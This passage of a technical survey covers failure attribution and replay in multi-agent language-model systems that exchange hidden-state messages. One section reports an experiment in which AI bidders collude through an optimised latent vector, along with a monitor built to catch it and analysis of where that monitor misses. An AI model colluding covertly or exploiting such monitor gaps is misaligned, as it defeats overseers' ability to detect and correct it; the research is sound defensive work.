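Brito and Baquero estimated that a complete run takes 2.4 seconds. At that rate, 1,024 combinations would take about 41 minutes and 1,048,576 would take 29 days. Runs with larger teams would probably take longer, but an engineer could run many combinations in parallel.

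A common shortcut is to sample the possible orders. The engineer starts with sound messages from every agent, restores the recorded messages one at a time in a random order, and notes which one brings back the failure. With 20 agents, testing 100 orders takes about 1,900 reruns. If restoring a message can cause the failure but never cure it, the standard error of each estimated Shapley value is at most 0.05.

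*Causal Agent Replay* improves on this by following each sampled order with its reverse, so A comes before B in exactly one of the two. A single pair of orders therefore gives the exact values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in both two-cause examples.

Another shortcut is to replace random groups of messages and fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from which messages were present. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes a method that does this for pieces of text in a model's context. Its formula is sparse, which means most pieces get a weight of zero. This could work well for a large team in which only a few messages matter, but a formula that adds up the weights can't represent a failure that happens only when two mistakes occur together.

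Some developers use removal scores instead of Shapley values to save computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses them to train teams of agents, because calculating the full Shapley values would be impractical. In Lu and colleagues' tests, removal scores used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that examine many combinations.

Asking a language model to predict what would happen without an agent takes even less computation, but Lu and colleagues found it unreliable. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, the predictions disagreed with actual reruns in 30% to 52% of cases. In most of these errors, the model predicted success but the real team failed. Predictions would probably be even less reliable for latent messages, because the predicting model couldn't read them as text.

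### What Causal Agent Replay does with text

Jaineet Shah designed *Causal Agent Replay* for agents whose steps are visible as text and tool calls. To test a step, the software restores the agent's state at that point, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this many times and compares the new failure rate with the original outcome. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier history, or switch to another model.

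Rerunning an early step also reruns every later step, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose a failed run has three steps, only the second matters, and the model makes the wrong choice there 30% of the time. Rerunning from the first step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, because the model also chooses again at the second step. Rerunning from the second step also gives 30%, while rerunning from the third leaves the rate at 100%.

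Shah's point-of-commitment rule selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, that is the second step, the last point at which choosing again could still prevent the failure. Shah tested the rule on a synthetic three-step process whose middle step was the planted cause, and the rule selected that step.

The rule picks one step, so it can't divide responsibility between two. To divide it, the software estimates Shapley values from sampled orderings of the steps. Shah tested the estimates on a synthetic process that failed only if two steps both went wrong, with a third step that had no effect. The Shapley values should have totaled 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps went wrong 30% of the time when the software repeated it.

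The exact values follow from these probabilities. The process always fails if both bad choices stay fixed. It fails 30% of the time if only one stays fixed, and 9% of the time if neither does. Each step therefore has a Shapley value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.30) = 0.455$$

The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third, with a total of 0.909. Testing one step at a time gives a much less useful result. Repeating the process from the earlier of the two steps lowers the failure rate by 91 percentage points, and repeating it from the later one lowers it by 70. These add up to 161 points, but repeating both steps can lower the rate by at most 91. Shah also found that the single-step effects added up to more than the true total.

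### What carries over to vectors

The Shapley calculation works the same way for latent messages, because it uses only the outcome for each combination. Choosing replacements for the messages outside the combination is difficult. *Causal Agent Replay* has the same model choose again, but a LatentMAS agent before the last one would produce the same vectors every time. An engineer has to supply a different message, and the scores will depend on which one, just as zeroed and swapped caches gave different results in Cheng and colleagues' medical test.

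The point-of-commitment rule could work for a chain of latent agents if the engineer corrects each agent's contribution in turn and reruns the later agents. In the chain example, correcting A's message repairs the failure, but correcting only B's and C's entries doesn't, because A's mistake is still in the cache. The last correction that works is the one to A's message. The rule doesn't apply to specialists that work in parallel, since none of them comes last.

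Direct effects are in one respect easier to measure with latent messages than with text. Shah notes that isolating a step's direct effect in text would require using the same random numbers in runs whose texts have diverged, and leaves this for later work. In a LatentMAS chain, the engineer can instead hold B's and C's recorded entries fixed while changing A's.

Both kinds of system need a complete record. Chen, Sun and colleagues show that continuing a run from a recorded point gives an unbiased estimate of a message's value if the record contains everything that affects what follows, or if the system can resample any missing random parts. Their guarantee does not cover systems with unrecorded hidden state, such as a team that exchanges caches but logs only text. It could cover that team if the team also saved the caches, their order and the receiver's settings, and if nothing outside the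 record, such as a changing website, affected the result.

### Tests with planted faults

Shah argues that any method for finding the cause of a failure needs to be tested on failures whose cause is known. Researchers already do this for agents that leave readable records. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes software that inserts faults into five multi-agent systems, for instance by sending a task to the wrong agent or delaying a reply by about 15 seconds. The software saves the type and location of each fault in a separate file, so researchers can check whether a diagnostic tool finds the fault.

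As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have traced a group's answer to one agent by replaying latent messages. The nearest is the watermarking work by Beheshti and Xu, who located altered layers and identified a critic that had replaced its input. They got a similar result when the refiner replaced its input. The refiner's mark was present in all 500 runs, the planner's in two and the critic's in none. This identifies the agent that replaced the content, but it doesn't show whether the replacement changed the team's answer.

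Brito and Baquero's dishonest specialist was also a planted fault, and the Shapley values assigned it most of the responsibility for the promoted answer. Brito and Baquero report its average value and how often its value was positive, but not how often it had the highest value in the team. An engineer with one failed order would need to know this, because they would investigate the specialist with the highest value first.

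The warehouse system would suit a more complete test. Researchers could put a false stock figure in A's documents, a false delivery time in B's, or both, and record the resulting caches. They could then replay the failures without telling the investigators which documents had changed, and count how often the highest score went to the right specialist. With one fault among three specialists, guessing would be right a third of the time. The test should also include failures that need both faults and failures that either fault could cause alone. A method that replaces one message at a time could do well on single faults but miss every failure that either fault could cause alone.

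## Reading stored messages compared with replaying them

Replaying every combination of messages can take thousands of reruns, so an engineer might first study the recorded vectors. A classifier trained on many labelled caches can sometimes predict facts about a new one without a rerun. These predictions reveal some of what a message contains, but the engineer needs a replay or a similar comparison to find out whether the message affected the receiver.

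### What a classifier can read

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train it on vectors with known labels, such as "right answer" and "wrong answer", then count how often it labels new vectors correctly.

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, analyses a team of four agents that exchange hidden states while working on mathematics, multiple-choice science and programming. A linear boundary in the hidden states separated the tasks almost perfectly, and each agent's role could be predicted from the states with near-perfect accuracy. The states also contained some information about whether the answer was correct, and this information was strongest in the model's middle layers.

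In the warehouse example, the first two results would be of little use because the log already identifies the task and the sender. A sign that an answer was wrong would be more helpful, but that signal was equally strong in single agents working alone, so it comes from the underlying model, not collaboration. The four agents' hidden states also contained much of the same information. If the caches from specialists A, B and C all showed signs of an error, a classifier might flag all three without indicating where the error began.

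### Why readable information may go unused

Lowe and colleagues showed in games that a message can encode information without influencing the receiver. For the same reason, when Zhang and Emu can read from a message that the sender's answer is correct, they treat this as evidence only of what the message contains.

Suppose B's message consists of two numbers. The first, $m_1$, is 1 if B misread the timetable and 0 if it didn't. The second, $m_2$, is B's rating of the southern warehouse. The coordinator gives that warehouse the score

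$$s = 0 \cdot m_1 + 1 \cdot m_2$$

A probe could identify every misread timetable from $m_1$, even though changing $m_1$ would never change the coordinator's answer. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and a receiver may likewise ignore much of what a probe can read from them.

A probe can also miss information that the receiver uses. If the coordinator answered "south" whenever the two numbers had the same sign, its answer would depend entirely on the message, but no linear probe could predict it correctly for all four combinations of signs.

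Some latent teams don't seem to need their messages. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* (2026) reports that removing all transfer between agents left accuracy on mathematical and scientific reasoning about the same or better. In programming, the latent team did beat a single agent, but a team that exchanged text did much better. In mathematics and science, then, a classifier might read plenty of information in the messages that the receiver didn't need.

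### Reading and counterfactual comparison in the same auctions

Kaur and colleagues tested both approaches on the same events. In their simulated auctions, an auctioneer announces an item and a base price, each bidder scores a list of possible bids, and the highest bid wins. Some bidders form a cartel with instructions to keep bids low. In the latent attack, Kaur and colleagues replace the sender's normal message with a fixed vector, which they optimised beforehand to make the lowest bid more likely.

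They compared six conditions, holding the rest of the situation as constant as possible.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Independent | No cartel and no private message |
| Neutral latent | The sender passes on an ordinary private message |
| Text collusion | The cartel colludes in public text, and the private message is ordinary |
| Latent collusion | The receiver gets the optimised vector |
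| Neutral replacement | The receiver gets the sender's ordinary message instead of that vector |
| Blocked latent | The cartel's instructions remain, but no private message arrives |

Neutral replacement corresponds to a swapped message in a replay, and the blocked condition to an ablated one.

The monitor gives each event three scores. The anomaly score measures how unusual the message is. For each number $x_j$ in the recorded vector, the monitor learns the average $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ from neutral messages. The score is the average squared distance from normal:

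$$S_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

A typical neutral message scores about 1. The monitor doesn't learn from examples of attacks, so it could in principle flag a new kind of attack.

The influence score compares the receiver's probabilities for each bid, $p$, with its probabilities in a matched control, $q$. The control is the blocked condition if one is available, then a neutral message, then independent bidding. The score adds the fall in the average bid to a measure of how much the whole distribution changed:

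$$S_2 = \max\left(0,\ \mathbb{E}_q[a]-\mathbb{E}_p[a]\right) + 5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $a$ is the bid, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the receiver can bid 5, 10 or 15 credits above the base price. Without the message, it gives these options probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, for an average of 11.5 credits. With the message, the probabilities become 70%, 20% and 10%, and the average falls by 4.5 credits to 7. The divergence is about 0.63, so the influence score is 4.5 + 5 × 0.63, or about 7.7. The warehouse coordinator chooses among names instead of amounts, so an engineer could replace the first term with the increase in the probability of "south".

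The third score comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe each vector with a few features and rebuild the vector from them. The autoencoder uses at most 16 features at a time and learns only from neutral messages. The score rises if the network rebuilds a message poorly, or if the message activates features that were rare or absent in neutral messages. Kaur and colleagues treat this layer as an aid to interpreting alerts, not as a standalone detector.

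A combined score applies the three layers in sequence. An event's influence counts only if the event exceeds the anomaly threshold, and its sparse features count only if it also exceeds the influence threshold. 95% of neutral messages fall below each threshold.

### What the results show

Kaur and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

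| Score | Same model family | Different families | 25 to 100 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 0.758 | 0.628 | 0.500–0.667 |
| Influence | 0.814 | 0.734 | 1.000 |
| Sparse features | 0.781 | 0.629 | 0.500–0.667 |
| All three in sequence | 0.993 | 0.854 | 0.917–1.000 |

The first column averages four model families, and the second averages 36 combinations of sender, receiver and adapter. The last column gives the range over eight settings with Qwen3-0.6B. These figures are AUROCs, not the percentage of events that the monitor classifies correctly. With an AUROC of 0.854, one harmful message among 50 would rank below about seven harmless ones on average.

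The influence score had the highest average of the three layers in every column. For same-family pairs, combining the layers worked much better than any layer alone, so the layers must have made different mistakes.

The anomaly scores suggest that one of those mistakes was ranking a harmless condition above the collusive events. The layer scored exactly 0.750 for three of the four model families in the first experiment, which had four harmless conditions, and 0.667 in the five larger scaling settings in the second, which had three. A layer that ranked collusive events above every harmless condition except one would score 3/4 and 2/3.

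The exception was probably the blocked condition. The record includes the sender's vector even when the system withholds it, so the anomaly layer finds the same suspicious vector whether or not the receiver got it. The influence score can distinguish the two cases because a message that never arrives can't change a bid. Kaur and colleagues don't report scores by condition, so this explanation is an inference from the totals.

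In the three smallest scaling settings, the anomaly layer did no better than guessing, and the combined score was slightly worse than the influence score alone. The anomaly layer had only 1 or 3 neutral messages to learn from in those settings, compared with 7 to 19 in the larger settings. These results are therefore a poor test of how well a monitor could read messages after seeing thousands of normal ones.

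### How far the auction results can be trusted

The influence score's perfect result is less surprising given how the attack worked. Kaur and colleagues told the receiver to expect a private signal and infer its strategic intent. They had also optimised the vector to encourage low bids, the same effect the influence score measures. The scaling tests were also small. Each held-out test compared one collusive event with three harmless ones. There were 186 comparisons across all eight settings, and in the smallest setting a perfect score required only six correct comparisons.

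An accidental failure might be harder to detect. If specialist B misread the timetable, its cache could look like any other but contain the wrong delivery time. The combined score could then rank B's message too low, because a message below the anomaly threshold can never rank above one that exceeds it, however much it changed the answer. Using an anomaly score to decide which messages to replay first is therefore safer than using it to exclude messages from replay.

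The figures for same-family and cross-family pairs also count text collusion as a success for the monitor. In text collusion, the private message was ordinary and the collusion was in public text, which a person could have read. The 0.993 figure therefore doesn't measure how well the monitor detects latent collusion. Pooling the two kinds of collusion may even have hidden a better result for latent collusion. With Qwen3-0.6B, the influence score was 0.735 when text collusion counted and 1.000 in the scaling runs, which counted only latent collusion. Other details differed between the experiments, so pooling may not explain the whole gap.

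The influence score needs a control for every event. The auction experiment supplied these controls, including for the events used to test the monitor. An engineer with a complete record can create a blocked control by rerunning the receiver once. A neutral control takes more work because it requires the message the sender would have produced under harmless instructions. To stop a harmful bid, a live monitor would have to compute the control before the bidder acted.

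Kaur and colleagues also tested whether replacing collusive messages could undo their effect. They defined recovery as

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from neutral bidding after the intervention}}{\text{distance from neutral bidding without it}}$$

Replacing everything with the matched neutral runs necessarily gave 100% recovery, because those same runs define neutral bidding and the remaining distance is therefore zero. Kaur and colleagues describe this result as a sanity check. When they applied the replacement to a quarter, half and three-quarters of the selected cartel agents and gave the others a written instruction not to collude, recovery was 34.7%, 70.1% and 93.0%, respectively.

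The full intervention also reduced the share of low cartel bids by 47.3 percentage points. Part of that reduction may not have come from the messages, because the intervention also reran selected senders with neutral instructions. Compared with independent bidding, latent collusion reduced reported revenue by 11 to 12 credits for three model families and by 0.6 for the fourth. That comparison also changed the cartel's instructions along with the message. Comparing latent collusion with the blocked condition would better isolate the message's effect.

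A general instruction to all the agents reduced low bids by 29.5 points but achieved only 2.9% recovery. The bidders made fewer low bids without returning to normal bidding, so an engineer should check whether normal behavior returns as well as whether the bad outcome disappears.

### How accurately models can find failures in text logs

When agents communicate in text, investigators can ask a language model to read the log and name the step that caused the failure. When researchers introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task in 2025, the best method identified the right step about 14% of the time. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several by asking them directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the benchmark's shorter runs, at 52.4%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8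 scored highest on the longer runs, at 39.3%. Stronger models have since come out and may score higher.

A method that organises the log before a model reads it can help cheaper models. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) link steps in *CoLFA* that hand work to one another or contain the same distinctive details, then ask the model to choose among them. The method scored 44.6% to 46.7% on all of Who&When, depending on the model, but only 21.8% and 23.6% with the two models tested on LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps.

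Accuracy also depends heavily on where the failures come from. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying part of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier that found the right step in 90.9% of the benchmark's text logs. The same method, trained and tested on natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant, found the right step in only 27.1%. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) found a similar but smaller gap. Its method scored 31.0% and 54.0% on the two parts of Who&When, and between 56.6% and 80.9% on three systems from *Who&When Pro*.

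Inserted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, and they can also leave clues that a real failure wouldn't. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs from one system, the inserted error could be identified from the log because it was the only step that differed from the orchestrator's own record of its instructions. They removed that record before testing. A benchmark that plants faults in latent messages would carry the same risk, because an artificial vector might be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to the failure.

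### Reading and rerunning the same text failures

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, compared reading logs with rerunning the system on the 220 natural failures in TraceElephant. An agent that could search the complete logs found the right step in 30.3% of cases. When it could also rerun the system from suspected steps and test changes, it found the right step in 33.3%, or about seven more failures. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.7%.

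This small gain may understate the value of rerunning. The agent first proposed suspects from the log and then tested them, so it could easily fail to test a cause it had overlooked while reading. The score also measured agreement with human annotators. Their independent judgements of the decisive step agreed at only 0.64 before they discussed the difficult cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

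The annotators judged responsibility as well as cause. If one agent made a mistake that a later verifier should have caught, they blamed the verifier, and a rerun can't confirm that choice.

When text logs left out what each agent received, the log-reading agent's step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. Text logs also leave out latent messages, so log reading is probably less accurate on latent systems than on text systems.

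### Using a model's hidden states to find the faulty step

Researchers have also combined the two kinds of reading by running a model over a text log and examining the model's hidden states. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on these states to find the faulty step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 runs, but the probes did better than asking the model directly for all seven models tested. However, the hidden states come from the model reading the log, not from the agents that failed.

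*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem that could also affect latent messages. After an early mistake, later steps often look more abnormal than the mistake itself, for example because an agent keeps retrying a tool after giving it the wrong input. Scoring each step separately can therefore rank a consequence above its cause. The paper's method uses attention to estimate which earlier steps each later step drew on, then passes some of the later steps' scores back to those earlier steps. On the shorter Who&When runs, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%.

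If the warehouse specialists worked in a chain, A's mistake about the northern warehouse could make C's cache look the most unusual. The engineer might get back to A by following the attention weights backward, but these only suggest that C drew on A's entries. The engineer would still have to confirm A's role by replaying the chain with A's message corrected.

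## Whether a replay reproduces the original run when agents are stochastic

Every test of an edited message depends on whether replaying the unedited messages reproduces the original answer. Often it doesn't, because the warehouse coordinator can answer "south" in one run and "north" in the next when given the same messages.

### Where the variation comes from

Token sampling is the most familiar source of randomness. The software draws a random number to choose each token, unless developers use greedy decoding (also called temperature 0), which always takes the most probable token. These numbers come from a fixed sequence, or stream, that depends on a starting value called the seed. A rerun gets the same numbers only if it starts at the same place in the stream.

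Greedy decoding removes the random draw but not all the variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the order varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level arithmetic programs, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. The documentation of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, also lists varying batch sizes as the main cause.

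These differences can change the text whenever two tokens are nearly tied for most likely. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs began with the same 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". A coordinator that replies with one word has fewer chances to diverge than one that first writes a page of reasoning.

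Rounding differences may affect latent messages more than text messages. A text message stays exactly the same as long as the agent picks the same tokens, but a latent message includes the rounding differences themselves. Loading a cache can also change the order of addition, because some attention kernels process cached and new tokens in separate blocks. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones take five blocks, while the same 128 tokens processed together take four. An engineer who recomputes everything from text in one pass may therefore get slightly different numbers from a live run that started with a cache.

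Tool behavior and message timing also vary between runs. A service may fail at random, for example. Timing can affect the random numbers too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a benchmark in which several parallel tasks share one random stream, so the numbers each task gets depend on which task draws first.

### What exact and distributional replay can support

An exact replay reproduces the original computation bit for bit, while a distributional replay reproduces the original spread of outcomes over many reruns but not each individual run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators should state which kind their claim requires, then report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which unedited reruns agree with the live run. They found no certificate reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

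Exact replay supports a claim about one particular run. The engineer can keep the coordinator's random numbers the same, replace B's message with a sound one, and rerun once to see whether the failure still happens. However, if "south" and "north" were nearly tied, almost any edit might have changed the answer, so the engineer should also try edits that ought to make no difference.

Distributional replay estimates how much a message changes the probability of failure. Suppose the coordinator fails in 80% of reruns with B's original message and 40% of reruns with a sound one. The original message then raises the failure rate by 40 percentage points. Tian and Pearl's formulas put the probability that a sound message would have prevented this particular failure between 50% and 75%, and more reruns wouldn't narrow that range to a single number.

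Developers can't tell from one failure whether a distributional replay is faithful, because the live run gives only one outcome. The original coordinator could have answered "south" in that run whether its chance of doing so was 80% or 20%. Developers would have to measure the certificate beforehand, on many ordinary runs.

### Copies that agree with one another but not with the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested exact replay in November 2026 in a simulated tool-using environment. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so the only randomness came from tool calls, which failed 5% or 20% of the time. They saved 24 states partway through runs and restored five copies of each. The copies' hashes matched those of the saved states.

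With the same seed as the live run, the five copies behaved the same as each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and 20 states at the 20% rate. The snapshots didn't record how far the live run had advanced through its random stream.

Suppose the stream begins 0.62, 0.71, 0.03, 0.48, and a tool call fails if its number is below 0.05. The live run makes two calls before the snapshot, so its next call draws 0.03 and fails. Every copy makes the same error of restarting the stream at 0.62, so that call succeeds in all of them and their results agree.

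Comparing the copies with each other can't reveal an error they share. The hashes couldn't reveal it either, since they covered only the snapshot's contents. They detected all 45 changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp deliberately made to saved fields, but the stream position wasn't one of those fields. When the researchers saved and restored the position, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states at both failure rates. Rerunning each state from the beginning with the same seed worked equally well.

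Without a seed, the copies disagreed with each other in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which would at least have alerted an engineer to the problem. Setting the seed hid the problem without solving it. The same could happen with the warehouse coordinator, because five intact reruns from one seed provide no more evidence than one, even if they all agree.

The final grade never changed because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so checking only the outcome would have made the replay look perfect. A real agent might respond to a failed call by trying something else, which this experiment didn't test. Even with 24 matches out of 24, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 14% if the states were a random sample. Lowering that limit to roughly 1% would take about 300 matches without an exception.

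### Replaying 71 failed runs in AppWorld

AppWorld is a set of simulated phone, music, payment and other apps that agents operate by writing code. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, also from November 2026, replays all 71 failures in an archive of 147 AppWorld runs. The replays execute the code the agents originally wrote, so they involve no token sampling.

The study compares two ways of controlling randomness. The first uses the settings declared in the archive, including a seed. The second also resets the random generator before every interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 failures matched the archive in two separate processes.

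| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

One run was too slow to finish under either method. Most of the other mismatches involved login tokens, because AppWorld sets their expiry times at random. All 41 runs with at most one login matched under both methods. Of the 30 with more logins, only one matched under the declared settings, and 27 matched with the resets. The different token usually didn't affect the final database. But because the code was held fixed, these replays can't show whether a live model would have acted differently after reading a different token.

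Four runs matched the archive in printed output and test results but differed in stored data, including password-reset codes. Comparing only test results would not have revealed these differences.

Another run passed every check under both methods, but the two replays responded differently to new requests. Given the same password reset request, they stored different codes. The codes matched when both replays received the same random numbers. In a further test, resetting the random number generator made repeated logins produce identical tokens, so logging out of one session cancelled a token that a later request needed. That request failed, but it succeeded in the replay with distinct tokens.

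This is a particular problem for edited replays, because an edit can lead a run into states the original never reached, where it may depend on details that nobody compared. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found another hidden detail in AppWorld, where their software ignored restored database files, without an error message, until they cleared connections it still held in memory. After that, all 25 restored copies matched.

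### How often a failed agent succeeds with no change

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often agents recover by chance. Its simulated back office is deterministic, but the agents working in it sample at random. In each test, the software repeats the recorded actions up to a chosen step and checks that every observation matches byte for byte. It then replaces the next action with one that a diagnosing model proposed, and the original agent continues from there five times. As a control, the agent also continues five times from its own original action.

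When Canale and Soulis resumed failed runs from randomly chosen steps without changing anything, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. Without a control, an engineer could count all of these successes as repairs.

The success rate also depended on where the replay began. At the steps chosen by the highest-scoring diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, unchanged actions led to success only about 4.5% of the time. The control replay therefore has to start at the same step as the edited one. For a latent message, the coordinator has to be rerun as many times with the intact messages as with the edited ones.

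Some failures were mostly bad luck. Canale and Soulis screened 143 runs by replaying each one unchanged. They kept failed runs whose replays succeeded at most 20% of the time and successful runs whose replays succeeded at least 80% of the time. Only 103 runs passed. In a separate trial with a stronger agent, three failures looked systematic because the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts, but unchanged replays of them succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. Editing any message in such a run would probably have seemed to help, because most replays succeeded without an edit.

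### Repeated runs in studies of latent messages

Zhang and Emu sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6 and used different seeds to get independent runs. When they repeated a run with an identical configuration, the output matched bit for bit. Random sampling therefore doesn't rule out exact replay of a latent system, at least on the single GPU they used.

Brito and Baquero did two repeat runs with greedy decoding, and none of the answers from the latent team or the text team changed. They describe this as a check on the stability of their software, since they didn't test random sampling.

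Their other results suggest that this stability may not hold across scripts. With the same model and questions, the latent team got 22 questions right in the main experiment and 21 in the unaltered runs that accompanied the attacks. Brito and Baquero compared each attack with the unaltered run from its own script, which avoids mistaking this difference for an effect of the attack. An engineer should likewise use the same code for the intact and edited reruns.

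Both studies repeated experiments under controlled conditions. A commercial coordinator would run on a server that also handles other requests, and the engineer might replay its messages weeks later on an idle machine. No published study of latent messages appears to have measured a replay certificate in that situation.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

Developers can prevent batch size from affecting the results by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests they process. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test with 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than with the ordinary software.

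Two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller slowdown. With two of SGLang's three attention programs, deterministic mode took 24% to 46% longer, 34% on average. In 50 trials, ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while deterministic mode always produced one. Users can also set a seed for each request, so that the same input and seed give the same token even at temperatures above 0. At launch, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, or models split across more than two GPUs.

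Support has since broadened. By November 2026, *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for vLLM, another widely used serving program, listed mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 among those tested, as well as hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. The feature also covered most models split across GPUs. It was still in beta, and the page warned that it might reduce performance but gave no figure. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, instead describes a method that verifies generated tokens and rolls back when the check fails. Only requests that need determinism incur the overhead.

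Deterministic mode has to be on during both the live run and the replay. If the engineer turns it on only afterwards, the reruns will agree with one another but may still differ from the live run, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's copies did. Developers therefore have to accept slower service before they know which runs will fail. They could instead save every request in the batch and replay them together, since the ordinary kernels in a model's forward computation usually give identical results for an identical batch. But they would then have to store other customers' requests with each record.

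A latent system adds steps, such as applying an adapter or LatentMAS's alignment matrix, that also sum many numbers. The serving software may not cover these steps, so developers would have to make them batch-invariant too. Running the replay on different software creates further differences. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers had to check every kernel call to make vLLM's results match exactly those of TorchTitan, a program for training models.

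Exact replay may be impossible when an outside company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to such a model, and none of four repeated calls gave the same text. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The sample is small, but when exact replay fails, the practical response is to rerun the system several times.

### How many reruns are needed

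Call each set of reruns with the same messages an arm. To tell a failure rate $p_1$ in the intact arm from $p_2$ in an edited arm, the approximate number of reruns per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. For failure rates of 80% and 40%, the calculation is

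$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.24)}{0.40^2} \approx 20$$

For 80% and 70%, it is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 290$$

The difference is a quarter as large, which alone makes the required number 16 times higher.

In the warehouse system, removing, swapping and noising the messages from the planner and each of the three specialists gives 12 edited arms. These can all share one intact arm. With 12 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 46% if the tests were independent. The last column corrects for this by dividing the 5% among the 12 tests.

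| Failure rates | Reruns per arm | Total for 13 arms | Total with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 | 260 | 455 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 1,027 | 1,794 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 | 3,783 | 6,617 |

Brito and Baquero estimate that a complete run takes 2.4 seconds, so 455 reruns would take 18 minutes and 6,617 would take about four and a half hours if the engineer ran them one after another. That is practical for a serious failure but not for every late order. A sensible approach would be to look for large effects first, then do more reruns for the messages that seem to matter.

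Very small samples can mislead. If a message has no effect and the coordinator fails half the time, two arms of five reruns each will differ by three or more failures about 11% of the time. Canale and Soulis also used five continuations per arm, but they drew their main conclusions from averages over 62 failures. Showing that a message had little or no effect takes even more runs than showing that it contributed to the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that, in their own proposed experiments, showing an effect to be smaller than 5 points in either direction would take about 1,500 effectively independent pairs.

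### Sharing random numbers between reruns

The engineer can often reduce these numbers by using the same random numbers in the intact and edited arms. The difference between the arms then depends less on chance and more on the message.

Suppose the coordinator answers with one word, which the software picks by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. The answer is "south" if the number is below 0.8 in the intact arm, or below 0.7 in the edited arm. If each arm draws its own number, the two answers will often differ by chance, but if both arms use the same number, they differ only when it falls between 0.7 and 0.8.

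Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 when the intact and edited runs fail, and 0 otherwise. The variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_1 - Y_2) = \operatorname{Var}(Y_1) + \operatorname{Var}(Y_2) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)$$

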